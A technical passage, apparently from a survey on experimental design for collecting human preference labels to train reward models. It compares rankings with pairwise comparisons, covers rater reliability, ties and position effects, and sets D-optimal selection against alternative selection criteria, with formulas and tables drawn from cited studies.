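A developer can measure the saving in the first weekly delivery by choosing half of the questions at random and half with the design. The developer can then fit a separate model to each half and test both on another random set of human answers to see which half was more useful. The test set has to be random because a design selects unusual questions, and accuracy on those can differ from accuracy on the questions the reward model will be used on in training.

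## How many options should a rater see, and do raters fit the model?

A developer can also get more out of a labelling budget by asking raters to rank more responses at a time. A ranking of four responses gives the order of six pairs, but it carries less information than six separate comparisons and takes longer than a single comparison. Learning from longer rankings also depends more on the Plackett-Luce model, and raters do not always behave as the model assumes.

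### What a ranking is worth

*Rank-order conjoint experiments*, by Vermeulen, Goos and Vandebroek, derives the Fisher information in rankings of three and four products for marketing research. Like the formula given earlier, theirs adds up the information from the successive choices and gives a matrix. The following calculation, which is not from their paper, reduces that matrix to a single number when all K items are equally good.

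When m equally good items remain, the rater picks each with probability 1/m, so each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs has a coefficient of 1/m² in the Fisher information. In a separate pairwise comparison, the coefficient is 1/4. The choice is therefore worth

$$4\cdot\frac{m(m-1)}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{m^2}=2\left(1-\frac1m\right)$$

pairwise comparisons. A full ranking consists of choices from K items, then K − 1, and so on down to two, so its total value is

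$$\sum_{m=2}^{K}2\left(1-\frac1m\right)=2(K-H_K),\qquad H_K=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1K$$

Every pair gets an equal share of this information. A rater who only picks the best item makes the first of these choices and no others. That choice gives as much information as 2(K − 1)/K comparisons, which is less than 2 for any number of items K.

| Items shown | Pairs | Value of a full ranking | Value of picking the best | Value of a ranking per item read |
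|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 1.5 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 15 | 7.1 | 1.7 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 45 | 14.1 | 1.8 | 1.41 |

The values change slightly when a developer can choose which pairs to ask about. With equal scores, a ranking of A, C and D from the earlier examples is worth 2.2 questions from the best pairwise design. This is a little below 2.3 because the ranking includes the less informative comparison of A with C.

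Vermeulen and colleagues also simulated 50 respondents who each saw nine sets of four products of unequal appeal. Asking for the second-best product as well as the best reduced the number of respondents needed by 38%, and asking for a full ranking reduced it by another 23%. Together, these reductions roughly halve the number, while the formula for equally good items predicts a 61% reduction. The simulated respondents followed the model exactly at every rank.

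The best questions hardly depended on how much of each set respondents ranked. Vermeulen and colleagues optimised one design for picking the best product and another for full rankings. When respondents ranked all four products, the first design needed only about 2% more respondents than the second, while a random design needed 20% more. A developer can therefore compute one design and decide later how many ranks to ask for.

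### Time and mistakes

A ranking of four saves labelling time only if it takes less than 3.8 times as long as a pairwise comparison of the same quality. Robinson, Ahrenshop and Kosmidis (2026), in *Ranked-choice conjoint experiments*, timed 2,837 members of an online survey panel as they judged fictional candidates for the US House of Representatives. Short profiles listed each candidate's party, age, career and other attributes. Each person answered four questions, which showed two, four or six candidates at a time. In the table, precision is one divided by the squared standard error of the estimated effects.

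| Candidates per question | Seconds for four questions | Precision, relative to pairs | Precision per minute, relative to pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 214 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 425 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 622 | 4.9 | 1.7 |

Robinson and colleagues report gains of 32% and 42% per minute, but those figures appear to be reductions in the product of variance and time. Reductions of that size correspond to about 50% and 70% more precision per minute.

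Rankings of three did worse in an earlier experiment with 2,211 people. Everyone judged 12 candidates and 12 federal budget proposals, either as six pairs or as four groups of three. Rankings gave around 30% more precision than pairs in both tasks, but took 40% longer for candidates and twice as long for budgets. Precision per minute was therefore about 8% lower for candidates and a third lower for budgets, although the extra time for budgets is a rough estimate. Respondents ranked by dragging labels into order, which takes some time even with three items. Robinson and colleagues suggest that ranking suits familiar things, such as candidates or consumer products, better than abstract lists of spending changes.

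As a check for mistakes, each person in the larger experiment later chose again between two of the earlier candidates. People who had compared pairs contradicted their earlier answer 13% of the time, and people who had ranked four or six did so about 22% of the time. If the repeated choice was equally reliable in all groups, the error rate per pair was about 7% in the pairwise questions and 17% in the rankings. Errors of this size should have shrunk the estimated effects by about a quarter. The estimates showed no clear sign of this, and none of the 20 effects differed significantly between pairs and rankings of four. People in the pairwise group may have contradicted themselves less because they remembered their earlier choices better.

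Robinson and colleagues recommend showing four profiles. Chatbot responses take much longer to read than a candidate's profile, which favours rankings if raters can keep all the responses in mind. Suppose each response takes a minute to read and choosing between two takes no extra time. A ranking of four then gives more information per minute than a choice between two, unless ordering the four takes more than 3.7 minutes on top of the reading.

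For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI asked raters to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. By the formula for equally good items, each ranking was worth between 3.8 and 12.3 comparisons. Zhao and Jun note that pairs are now standard, and Thekumparampil and colleagues argue that people cannot judge a large number of options well. Raters sometimes score several responses instead of ranking them. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbots, they scored each of two to four responses to a question, and researchers can convert these scores into pairs.

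A developer who now uses pairs could reasonably try a pilot with four responses next. The pilot should record the time per question and repeat some pairs later, because the results for political candidates may not hold for long answers about medicine or code.

### Similar responses that split the vote

Independence of irrelevant alternatives fails most clearly when a set contains near-copies. Suppose A and A′ are almost the same response, while B takes a different approach that half of the raters prefer. Those raters rank B first. The others rank it last, with A and A′ above it in either order, so nobody ranks B in the middle. Raters are split evenly between A and B, but the estimate of that split depends on how the developer fits the model.

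| Data and fitting method | Estimated share of raters who prefer B to A |
|---|---|
| Only the top choice | 67% |
| Full ranking, Plackett-Luce likelihood | 44% |
| Full ranking, split into equally weighted pairs | 50% |

With top choices alone, B looks twice as strong as A, because A and A′ each come first only a quarter of the time. With full rankings, every rater who puts A first also ranks A′ above B, and the model counts this second choice as new evidence against B. Splitting the rankings into pairs gives the right answer because half of the raters still place B above A when A′ is present. The full likelihood is more precise when the model is correct, but it is biased here.

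Near-copies also inflate the design's estimate of how much information a ranking provides. If all scores are equal under the model, a ranking of A, A′ and B counts as 1.6 comparisons between the two approaches. It is really worth only one, because once the order of A and B is known, the order of A′ and B adds no information. A D-optimal design can easily choose a set of ten with five copies of each approach. Ranking that set counts as 7.9 comparisons under the model but is still worth only one.

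The simplest remedy is to remove near-duplicates from the pool before computing the design. Economists also use nested logit models, in which similar options share part of their random noise. These need an extra parameter for each group of similar options, and the developer has to decide which responses belong together.

Robinson and colleagues tested whether adding an option changes people's preferences by showing respondents two earlier candidates with a new one and checking whether the first two kept their order. The order changed for 19% of people who had compared pairs, 22% of those who had ranked four, and 25% of those who had ranked six. But people who had ranked four were just as inconsistent when shown the same pair again without a new candidate, so most of the changes look like ordinary noise. Because the new candidates had random attributes, few would have been near-copies of the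 others, so the test could easily have missed vote splitting.

Robinson and colleagues also drew every attribute at random, so no candidate attribute appeared systematically alongside particular competitors. They show that the other candidates then bias the estimates only if their influence interacts with the attributes being compared. A D-optimal design lacks this protection because it may show the same few items together throughout, so any effect they have on one another recurs in every answer. A developer can guard against this by using random subsets for a fifth of the questions and checking whether the fitted model predicts those rankings as well as it predicts the rest. Since the other four fifths still follow the design, reaching the same uncertainty volume takes at most 25% more questions.

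### Careless lower ranks

A rater may think carefully about the best response and then put the rest in almost any order. Suppose three items have strengths 4, 2 and 1, and the rater chooses the top-ranked item according to the model but orders the other two at random. The second-strongest item then ranks above the weakest 57% of the time, instead of 67%. The strongest item ranks above the second-strongest 64% of the time, also instead of 67%, which is a much smaller error. Fitting the model to these rankings therefore makes the weaker items look too similar, and collecting more of them does not correct this.

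A design that assumes raters pay full attention also overvalues long lists. If raters take care over only the first two places in a ranking of ten equally good items, their careful choices give as much information as 3.6 pairwise comparisons, instead of the 14.1 expected from a ranking done carefully throughout. Vermeulen and colleagues limited their sets to three or four products because earlier researchers had found lower ranks less reliable in large sets.

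Robinson and colleagues found that the lower ranks held useful information. They fitted a model of individual preferences to four pairs per respondent and used it to predict whether that person would vote for a new candidate. They measured accuracy as the chance that the model scored a candidate the respondent would support above one the respondent would reject. Accuracy was 71% with one random pair from each ranking of six, compared with 70% for direct pairwise choices. It fell to 62% when they used only the top two candidates from each ranking. The top two are often close in appeal, so their order is less informative about what a person wants.

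*Two for the price of one* (2022) randomly assigned respondents to rank all the options, pick the best and then the worst, or pick the best and then the next best. First and second choices reflected different preferences, beyond any difference in consistency. Second choices were least useful when respondents had to pick the worst option, and respondents found full ranking easiest.

A developer who suspects that raters order the lower ranks carelessly can ask for only the top two or three items, or collect full rankings and drop the last choices from the likelihood. The remaining factors still form a valid likelihood, so dropping the last choices causes no bias if raters chose the top items carefully. With enough data, the developer can instead estimate a separate noise level for each rank and give the noisier choices less weight.

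### Position and ties

People who rank by dragging items into order tend to leave them near where they started. After adjusting for the candidates' attributes, Robinson and colleagues found that in the rankings of six, the candidate listed last at the start finished an average of 0.70 places lower than the one listed first. With four candidates, the difference was 0.20 places. They found no significant position effect in pairwise choices. If all six scores are nearly equal, a difference of 0.70 places corresponds to a score gap of about 0.47, which would raise a 50% preference to 61%.

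Random display order removes most of the resulting bias but leaves some extra noise. The order matters more with an optimised design because raters may answer the same question hundreds of times. If the software always lists a subset's items in stored order, the first item gets the same advantage every time. The developer should shuffle the items each time a question appears, and can also add display position to the model as a feature.

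Ties have zero probability in the Plackett-Luce model, but raters often can't tell two responses apart. Suppose 30 raters prefer A, 10 prefer B and 60 call it a tie. If the developer throws out the ties, A wins 75% of the remaining answers, which implies a score gap of 1.10. Counting each tie as half a win for each response gives A 60% and a gap of 0.41. The second estimate will be smaller whenever many raters see no difference. The developer can't use either calculation to predict how often ties should occur.

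Extensions of the Bradley-Terry model handle ties by adding them as a third outcome, with a parameter for how readily raters choose it. Allowing ties also changes which comparisons are useful. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when two responses have nearly equal scores, which is also when ties are most common. In one standard extension, if half the raters would call two equally good responses a tie, an answer about them gives only half the information that the ordinary model predicts. A design that ignores ties will therefore include such pairs too often.

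### Raters who differ in reliability

Some raters answer more consistently than others, and the same person may be more reliable on cooking than on tax law. If half of the raters choose at random and the other half prefer A 95% of the time, A wins only 73% of the comparisons. Fitting one model to all the answers shrinks a true score gap of 3 to about 1. The ranking stays correct when careless raters are spread evenly over the questions. If they mostly answer questions about one topic, the feature weights that matter for that topic will be too small.

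*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives each rater a reliability β for each topic and multiplies the score gap by it. If z is the feature difference between two responses, the information in the rater's answer is

$$\beta^2\,p(1-p)\,zz^\top,\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\beta z^\top\theta)}$$

Like ADPO, the algorithm always requests the answer that would most increase the determinant of the estimated information matrix, but it chooses the rater as well as the question. If the raters' reliabilities are known, its design approaches the D-optimal one for questions and raters together as the number of answers grows.

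The most reliable rater is not always the most informative. For a question with a fixed score gap u, a rater with reliability β gives the most information when βu is about 2.4, the same value as for the best gap with a single feature. If the gap is 4, the best reliability is therefore 0.6, because a more reliable rater would nearly always choose the better response. The paper takes this as a reason to include non-lawyers when judging legal questions, since they bring different insights. But its model assumes that all raters have the same preferences and differ only in how much noise they add, so the result doesn't show that different perspectives help. A developer who only wants to know which response is better should still ask the most reliable rater.

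In a simulation with five features, 20 raters and 10,000 possible questions, each method collected 1,000 answers. The paper reports the determinant of the errors' covariance matrix for each method. The fifth root of the ratio between two determinants is roughly how many times as many answers one method needs to match the other.

| What the method selects | Answers needed, relative to joint selection |
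|---|---|
| Questions and raters together | 1.0 |
| Questions by D-optimality, raters at random | 1.5 |
| Questions by Active Preference Optimization, raters at random | 2.2 |
| Questions by feature differences alone, raters at random | 2.4 |
| Raters by D-optimality, questions at random | 3.4 |
| Both at random | 8.1 |

Most of the improvement comes from choosing the questions. Even with joint selection, the average error in the weights was 1.25, larger than the length of the true weight vector, 1.12. The weights must have remained very uncertain in at least one direction, although the volume of the uncertainty region was small.

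Choosing 100 combinations at a time instead of one cut the computing time from 1,001 to 18 seconds but, by the same calculation, required about 11% more answers. The method also remained stable when the researchers added random errors of up to 3 to the reliabilities, which lay between 0 and 2. These errors only made raters look more reliable than they were, so the test doesn't cover cases where the developer wrongly judges a good rater careless.

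Choosing questions did less well on real preferences. The researchers converted PRISM's ratings into 42,306 comparisons and sorted the people into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics. They estimated a reliability for each combination of group and topic, then used each method to select up to 5,000 comparisons for a model with 3,072 features. For each test question, the model picked one of the two to four responses, and the researchers looked up the score a person had given that response.

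| What the method selects | Average score of the chosen responses, batches of 50 | Batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and raters together | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Raters by D-optimality, questions at random | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Questions by feature differences alone, raters at random | 68.8 | 68.7 |
| Both at random | 68.7 | 69.3 |
| Questions by D-optimality, raters at random | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Questions by Active Preference Optimization, raters at random | 66.2 | 66.1 |

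Joint selection had the best average, only 0.5 to 1.0 points above random selection. Choosing questions by D-optimality without choosing raters did slightly worse than random selection at both batch sizes. The estimates used to choose questions were probably poor because there were fewer than two answers per weight, compared with 200 in the simulation.

PRISM contains answers that people had already given, so this experiment could not test what happens when a developer sends a question to a particular rater. The researchers also needed preference data to estimate the 308 reliabilities before selection began, and the budget of 5,000 does not appear to include those data. To fix the scale, they set every group's reliability to 1 on one topic. Fixing a single value would have been enough, so they in effect assumed that all groups are equally reliable on that topic. A developer could instead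 give all raters a shared set of test questions and use their agreement to estimate reliability.

### Raters who want different things

Raters can disagree because their preferences differ, not only because they are careless. Suppose half of the raters strongly prefer a short response to a long one, with a score gap of 3, and the other half prefer the long one by the same amount. The responses split the vote evenly, so the fitted model gives them equal scores. The factor p(1 − p) is then at its maximum, and an adaptive design will keep treating the pair as highly informative. More answers will make the estimate of the even split more precise but won't reveal that there are two groups.

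The experiment by Robinson and colleagues shows signs that raters' tastes differ. When they allowed for any correlation among one person's answers, the standard errors for rankings of six items rose by a factor of 1.78. Splitting rankings into pairs would account for a factor of 1.53 if people otherwise answered independently. The remaining increase probably reflects lasting differences between people, so beyond some point a developer gains more by recruiting new raters than by asking the same people to rank more items.

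Who answers which question also matters. A D-optimal design may contain only a few distinct subsets, and if one rater answers all the questions about a particular subset, that person's taste becomes part of the estimated feature weights. Assigning raters to questions at random prevents this. Asking the same rater a few questions twice helps to separate inconsistency from disagreement, because a careless rater changes answers while a rater with unusual tastes repeats them.

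When the groups are known, the developer can estimate separate weights for each. With four groups and no shared weights, this takes about four times as many answers for the same precision in every group. Models that let each group's weights vary around a common average need fewer answers when the groups are similar. Whichever questions the raters answer, a developer who trains a single chatbot for everyone must still decide how to combine the groups' scores.

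## Is D-optimality the right goal for a preference model?

A D-optimal design is meant to estimate all the weights θ precisely, but developers rarely need the weights themselves. A search company needs its pages in the right order, and a chatbot developer may only need a good response to each prompt, or a language model that performs well after training. Developers can meet each of these goals despite large errors in some directions of θ, and the answers used to estimate those directions could have been more useful for estimating others.

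### Which preferences are still in doubt

Suppose a developer has a confidence interval of [1, 3] for the score gap between one pair of responses and [−0.2, 0.4] for another pair. G-optimality favours asking about the first pair, because its interval is more than three times as wide. But that whole interval is above zero, so the developer already knows which response is better. The second interval contains zero, so either response could be better. If the estimate stays at 0.1, this interval must shrink to a third of its width to exclude zero, which takes about nine times as many answers.

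Zhao and Jun therefore divide each pair's uncertainty by its score gap. Their ideal design minimises the largest value of this ratio, squared here for convenience:

$$\rho^*=\min_\pi\max_z\frac{z^\top M_\pi^{-1}z}{(z^\top\theta)^2}$$

Here z is the feature difference of a pair, and $M_\pi$ is the average information under the design π, which includes the factor p(1 − p). The number of answers needed to get every preference right is roughly proportional to the largest ratio.

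For the four responses with true weights (2, 1), the designs compare as follows:

| Design | Share of questions | Answers needed to settle every pair, relative to the best |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty divided by gap | B–C 32%, C–D 68% | 1.0 |
| D-optimal with the true p(1 − p) | B–C 50%, C–D 50% | 1.4 |
| Uniform | each pair 17% | 2.9 |
| D-optimal with feature differences only | A–D 46%, B–C 43%, C–D 11% | 3.7 |

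C and D are the hardest pair to order because their features differ a lot while their scores differ by only 1, so a small error in the weights can reverse them. The D-optimal design based on feature differences does worse than uniform sampling here because almost half of its questions compare A with D, where nearly every rater picks A.

However, a developer would have to know the true weights to compute the best design. That design also uses two thirds of the questions on the two worst responses, which is strange if the developer only wants to find the best response.

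### Two ways to find the close pairs

Zhao and Jun's first algorithm learns which pairs are close as it goes along:

1. Ask a first batch of questions chosen by a G-optimal design, and fit θ.
2. Use the fitted θ to compute a design that gives precise predictions for the pairs still in doubt.
3. Collect enough answers to estimate the gaps of those pairs to within a tolerance ε, and refit.
4. Drop every pair whose estimated gap is larger than ε, halve ε, and return to step 2.

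When no pairs remain, raters answer all the questions from steps 2 to 4 again, and the developer fits the final model to the new answers. The new answers are needed because the confidence intervals are valid only if the choice of questions doesn't depend on the answers used for fitting. Repeating the questions roughly doubles the labelling cost of those rounds.

Zhao and Jun prove that, with high probability, the algorithm orders every pair correctly after a number of answers proportional to ρ*, apart from logarithmic factors and an initial batch of answers. For 100 pairs with 15 features, gaps of at most 1 and 95% confidence, their formula gives an initial batch of more than six million answers. In a simulation of this size, they used a practical version that started with 75.

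They also prove a lower bound for any method that orders all pairs correctly with probability at least 1 − δ. Such a method must be able to rule out every weight vector that would reverse at least one preference. The expected number of answers is therefore at least

$$\log\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}\;\min_\pi\max_{\theta'}\frac{1}{\sum_z\pi(z)\,\mathrm{KL}_z(\theta,\theta')}$$

where θ′ ranges over those weight vectors and $\mathrm{KL}_z$ measures how well one answer about pair z distinguishes θ from θ′. Zhao and Jun show that this is at least 8κρ* log(1/(2.4δ)), where κ is the smallest p(1 − p) that the limit on score gaps allows. With 95% confidence and gaps of at most 2, that comes to about 1.8ρ*. The two bounds therefore agree on the importance of ρ*, but the lower bound contains no start-up cost. The algorithm is close to optimal only when some pairs are so close that ρ* outweighs that cost.

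The second algorithm is much simpler. After each answer, it asks about the pair with the largest value of

$$D(z)-|z^\top\hat\theta|$$

where D(z) is half the width of the pair's confidence interval. This is how much the interval must still shrink to exclude zero. It is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 for the interval [−0.2, 0.4] and 1 − 2 = −1 for [1, 3], so the algorithm asks about the pair that is still in doubt.

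Zhao and Jun analyse this algorithm for one special case, in which each of d questions concerns a different weight and all the score gaps are 1 except for one small gap ε. Always asking about the widest interval takes on the order of d/ε² answers, because all the questions come up almost equally often. The second algorithm stops asking about a pair once its direction is clear, so it takes only on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 weights and ε = 0.1, by the formulas in their proof, always asking about the widest interval takes about 56 times as many answers. They don't prove a comparable result for pairs that share features.

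### Results on stored and simulated preferences

Zhao and Jun used the second algorithm in their experiments on Anthropic's dialogue data. Over 50 runs, the resulting reward model predicted held-out preferences more accurately on average than models trained using five other selection methods. D-optimal selection did well at first but improved little towards the end. Uncertainty sampling, which selects comparisons with the smallest predicted gaps, started slowly and later came close to their algorithm.

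This fits the idea that a developer should first learn all the weights roughly and then concentrate on the close pairs. Zhao and Jun attribute the slowdown to D-optimal selection not using the raters' answers. But their formula includes p(1 − p) calculated from the current estimate, so the selection does use the answers, though only to judge how informative a question is.

An earlier version of the paper, *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment*, included two more datasets. The new method was also the most accurate throughout on UltraFeedback, but uncertainty sampling caught up with it on Nectar. The method's advantage in choosing the best of eight responses is less certain, because some confidence intervals for the comparisons included zero.

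Zhao and Jun tested their first algorithm in a simulation on 100 pairs with 15 features. Sixty pairs had gaps between 0.61 and 1, and the other 40 had gaps between 0.045 and 0.09 and much shorter feature differences. They counted the pairs whose estimated gap was larger than its uncertainty, and their algorithm had the highest count after both 10,048 and 20,000 answers. Uncertainty sampling did far worse than every other method because it kept choosing the 40 close pairs, which share a single direction apart from the direction of θ, and neglected the rest. Asking only about close preferences is therefore a poor strategy even for someone who wants to resolve them.

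### Choosing a good response

A developer who wants one good response to each prompt can measure regret, the score lost by choosing the wrong response. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) uses an optimal design to keep the largest regret over all prompts small. Its method, ODPO, first collects the candidate responses and computes an approximately G-optimal design with the Frank-Wolfe method. Raters then answer all the questions, and the developer fits θ once and picks the response with the highest fitted score for each prompt.

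If a* is the feature vector of the best response and â that of the chosen one, the fitted model gives â at least as high a score as a*. The regret is therefore at most the error in their predicted score gap:

$$\theta^\top(a^*-\hat a)\;\le\;(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top(a^*-\hat a)$$

By the same Cauchy-Schwarz argument as in the earlier guarantees, the regret is at most of order d/√T, ignoring logarithms.

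Scheid and colleagues also prove that no method can do better than this order in the worst case. For any method, there are responses and weights for which the regret is at least about d/(600√T), if d is at least 16 and T is at least d². But the constants in the two bounds are very far apart. Scores in this setting lie between −1 and 1, so the regret can never exceed 2. With 36 features, the upper bound on the average regret stays above 2 until raters have given more than four million answers.

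The result depends on having all the candidates before choosing. If prompts arrive one at a time and the developer has to pick a pair for each before seeing the next, some sequences of prompts keep the regret above a fixed level no matter how many answers raters give. Scheid and colleagues also explain why a developer looking for the best response shouldn't compare only the leading candidates. Two excellent responses may have nearly the same features, so comparing them reveals little about θ. A comparison with a worse but different response can be more useful.

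Zhao and Jun object that regret measures only the choice of the top response. A reward model can have zero regret and still put the second- and third-best responses in the wrong order. This matters for reinforcement learning, where the reward model scores whatever responses the language model produces, including mediocre ones.

### Training a good policy

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, start from the final trained language model, called the policy. They study policies trained by direct preference optimisation and measure a policy's quality by its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The loss is the difference in quality between the trained policy and the best possible one.

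Let F be the covariance of the responses' features when the best policy generates them, averaged over prompts. If a feature hardly varies among those responses, an error in its weight has little effect on what the policy does. Han and colleagues prove that the loss lies between two constant multiples of

$$(\hat\theta-\theta)^\top F\,(\hat\theta-\theta)$$

The covariance of the errors in $\hat\theta$ is roughly proportional to $V_\pi^{-1}/T$, so the average loss is roughly proportional to

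$$\frac{1}{T}\operatorname{tr}\left(F\,V_\pi^{-1}\right)$$

They prove an upper bound of this form for direct preference optimisation when there are enough answers. They also prove a lower bound of the same form, averaged over a prior for θ, for every way of fitting the policy to the same questions. A developer should therefore choose the design with the smallest trace.

Take a developer with one question about politeness and one about spelling, each comparing responses that differ by 1 in that feature alone. Suppose that politeness has a variance of 1 among the best policy's responses, while spelling has a variance of 0.01 because nearly all of them are spelled correctly. If a share w of the questions is about politeness, the trace is

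$$\frac{1}{w}+\frac{0.01}{1-w}$$

The average loss is smallest when 91% of the questions are about politeness. A D-optimal design divides the questions equally between the features and needs 67% more answers to reach the same average loss. With d features, only one of which varies much, the D-optimal design could need almost d times as many answers.

Like D-optimality but unlike A-optimality, this criterion doesn't depend on the units of the features, because changing a feature's units changes F and V in ways that cancel out.

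The best policy is unknown before training, so Han and colleagues compute F from the starting model. The penalty keeps the trained policy close to that model, and they prove that their design's trace is within a constant factor of the smallest possible. The factor depends on how far the best policy is from the starting model, so the guarantee is weaker when training is meant to change the model a lot. Their proofs also assume that the preference model is correct, and that the possible responses to every prompt differ in every direction of θ that comparisons can reveal. If a prompt had only eight possible responses, the second assumption could hold for at most seven such directions.

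In two simulations, designs based on the starting model did almost as well as designs based on the true θ, and better than uniform sampling. The worst method was to compare the responses the starting model was most likely to give. The starting models had strong preferences among their own responses, so this method kept comparing the same few.

In the first test on a language model, GPT-2-large completed film reviews and a sentiment classifier scored them. Han and colleagues chose 175 comparisons, either from 1,000 prompts with two responses each or by picking one pair from eight responses to each of 175 prompts. In both cases, the chosen comparisons led to higher rewards than the first comparisons on the list, at the same distance from the starting model.

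In the second test, they selected 80,400 or 96,480 of the 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's data to train the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4.1 compared the trained model's responses with the preferred responses in the dataset, using 500 test prompts at each of three sampling temperatures. In every case, training on the selected pairs gave a higher win rate than training on the first pairs in the file.

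These tests don't show that minimising the trace works better than D-optimality, because Han and colleagues didn't include a D-optimal design. A random half of the file would also have been a fairer comparison than the first half, which may be a poor sample of the whole if the file is sorted by type.

### Information gain

A developer with a prior for θ can also pick the question whose answer should reduce the uncertainty about θ most. For a pairwise comparison, the expected information gain is

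$$h(\mathbb{E}[p])-\mathbb{E}[h(p)],\qquad h(p)=-p\log_2p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where p varies with the plausible weights. If half of these weights predict that 90% of raters will prefer the first response and half predict 10%, the gain is 0.53 bits. If all of them predict an even split, the gain is zero, because the answer can't tell them apart. Uncertainty sampling treats these two cases alike, since the average prediction is 50% in both.

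With many answers, the distribution of plausible weights is approximately normal, and its entropy depends on the determinant of its covariance matrix. Maximising the information gain is then nearly the same as D-optimal selection with p(1 − p) included, though the two differ more when there are few answers. Maximising it requires a prior and more computation, as a Bayesian D-optimal design does.

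### Is a near-tie worth settling?

Zhao and Jun treat every wrongly ordered pair as equally bad, as the ranking loss does, so a large share of the budget can go to close pairs. The next table shows roughly how many raters must compare two responses directly for the majority to have a 95% chance of picking the better one. Its costs assume $1.30 per answer.

| Score gap | Raters who prefer the better response | Answers needed | Cost |
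|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 11 | $14 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 43 | $56 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1,080 | $1,400 |
| 0.05 | 51.2% | 4,330 | $5,600 |

After paying $5,600 to settle a gap of 0.05, the developer has a response that 51.2% of raters prefer instead of one that 48.8% prefer. For a chatbot, this is almost never worth the money. Similarly, Scheid and colleagues reject finding the single best response as a goal because the gap between the top two can be arbitrarily small.

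The expected score lost on a pair is its gap multiplied by the chance of choosing wrongly. After 100 direct answers, the expected loss is largest, at 0.034, for a gap of about 0.15. With a gap of 0.01, the developer is almost as likely to choose wrongly as correctly, but the expected loss is only 0.005. Someone who cares about regret should therefore stop asking about a pair once any remaining mistake would be small.

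Small systematic errors can also make a near-tie impossible to settle. Suppose two responses differ by 0.05, and the worse one always appears first and gains 0.1 from its position. More answers will then only make the developer more confident in the wrong order. A missing feature can have the same effect. Zhao and Jun's first algorithm might never stop if there is an exact tie, which their theorems don't cover.

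A simple remedy is to choose the smallest gap that matters, such as 0.2, and replace any smaller gap in the criterion with that value. In the earlier example with 100 weights and one gap of 0.1, this reduces the total number of answers by about a third. The practical version of Zhao and Jun's first algorithm already sets such a minimum but lowers it as answers accumulate. A developer could stop lowering it at 0.2.

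Near-ties can still be good questions when the two responses have very different features, because the answers give a lot of information about θ. An adaptive D-optimal design already favours such pairs. But the close pairs in Zhao and Jun's simulation had such small feature differences that each answer gave about 1/40 as much information as an answer about one of the other pairs.

### The case for D-optimality

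Like any fixed design, a D-optimal design based on feature differences needs no earlier answers and lets raters work in parallel. Zhao and Jun's criterion depends on the score gaps, which the developer can estimate only after raters have answered many questions. Scheid and colleagues consider it unrealistic to wait for feedback after every question, but think it is practical to update the design between batches.

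A D-optimal design also minimises the largest prediction variance. This worst-case protection is useful when nobody knows yet which preferences will be close. The trace criterion can also be used before any answers are collected, but it relies on the starting model to determine which errors will matter. If training later moves the model towards responses it rarely gave at first, the developer may have few answers about the features of those responses.

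The data from a D-optimal design are also easier to reuse. In the example with 100 weights, Zhao and Jun's method stops asking about most of the weights once it is clear that they are positive. This is enough to order the current pairs, but a new response might have more of one feature and less of another, and then the developer needs to know which weight is larger. With the same total budget, always asking about the weight with the widest interval would lower the variance for each of the 99 larger weights by 44%, but would make the variance for the small one 56 times higher.

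The criteria can also be combined. Zhao and Jun's first algorithm begins with a G-optimal design, which is also D-optimal by the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem. A developer who receives labels weekly could use a D-optimal design for the first batch or two, then ask more about the pairs whose order matters and is still uncertain. The early success of D-optimal selection on Anthropic's data supports using it first, and a developer with money for only one batch has little reason to use anything more complicated.

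| Goal | What the design optimises | What the developer must know | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise weights and score gaps | Largest determinant of V | Features | Error bounds, and 40% to 70% fewer questions in simulations by Mukherjee and colleagues |
| Correct order of every pair | Smallest worst ratio of uncertainty to gap | Features and estimated gaps | Upper and lower bounds, and higher accuracy than D-optimal selection on Anthropic's data (Zhao and Jun) |
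| A good response to each prompt | Smallest worst prediction variance, which gives the same designs as D-optimality | Features | Bounds that match except for constants and logarithms, with no experiments (Scheid and colleagues) |
| A good trained policy | Smallest trace of $FV^{-1}$ | Features and a starting model close to the best policy | Matching bounds up to constants, and better results than uniform sampling in simulations, but no test against D-optimality (Han and colleagues) |
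| The most learned from each answer | Largest expected information gain | Features and a prior for the weights | Best results with few annotations in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* |
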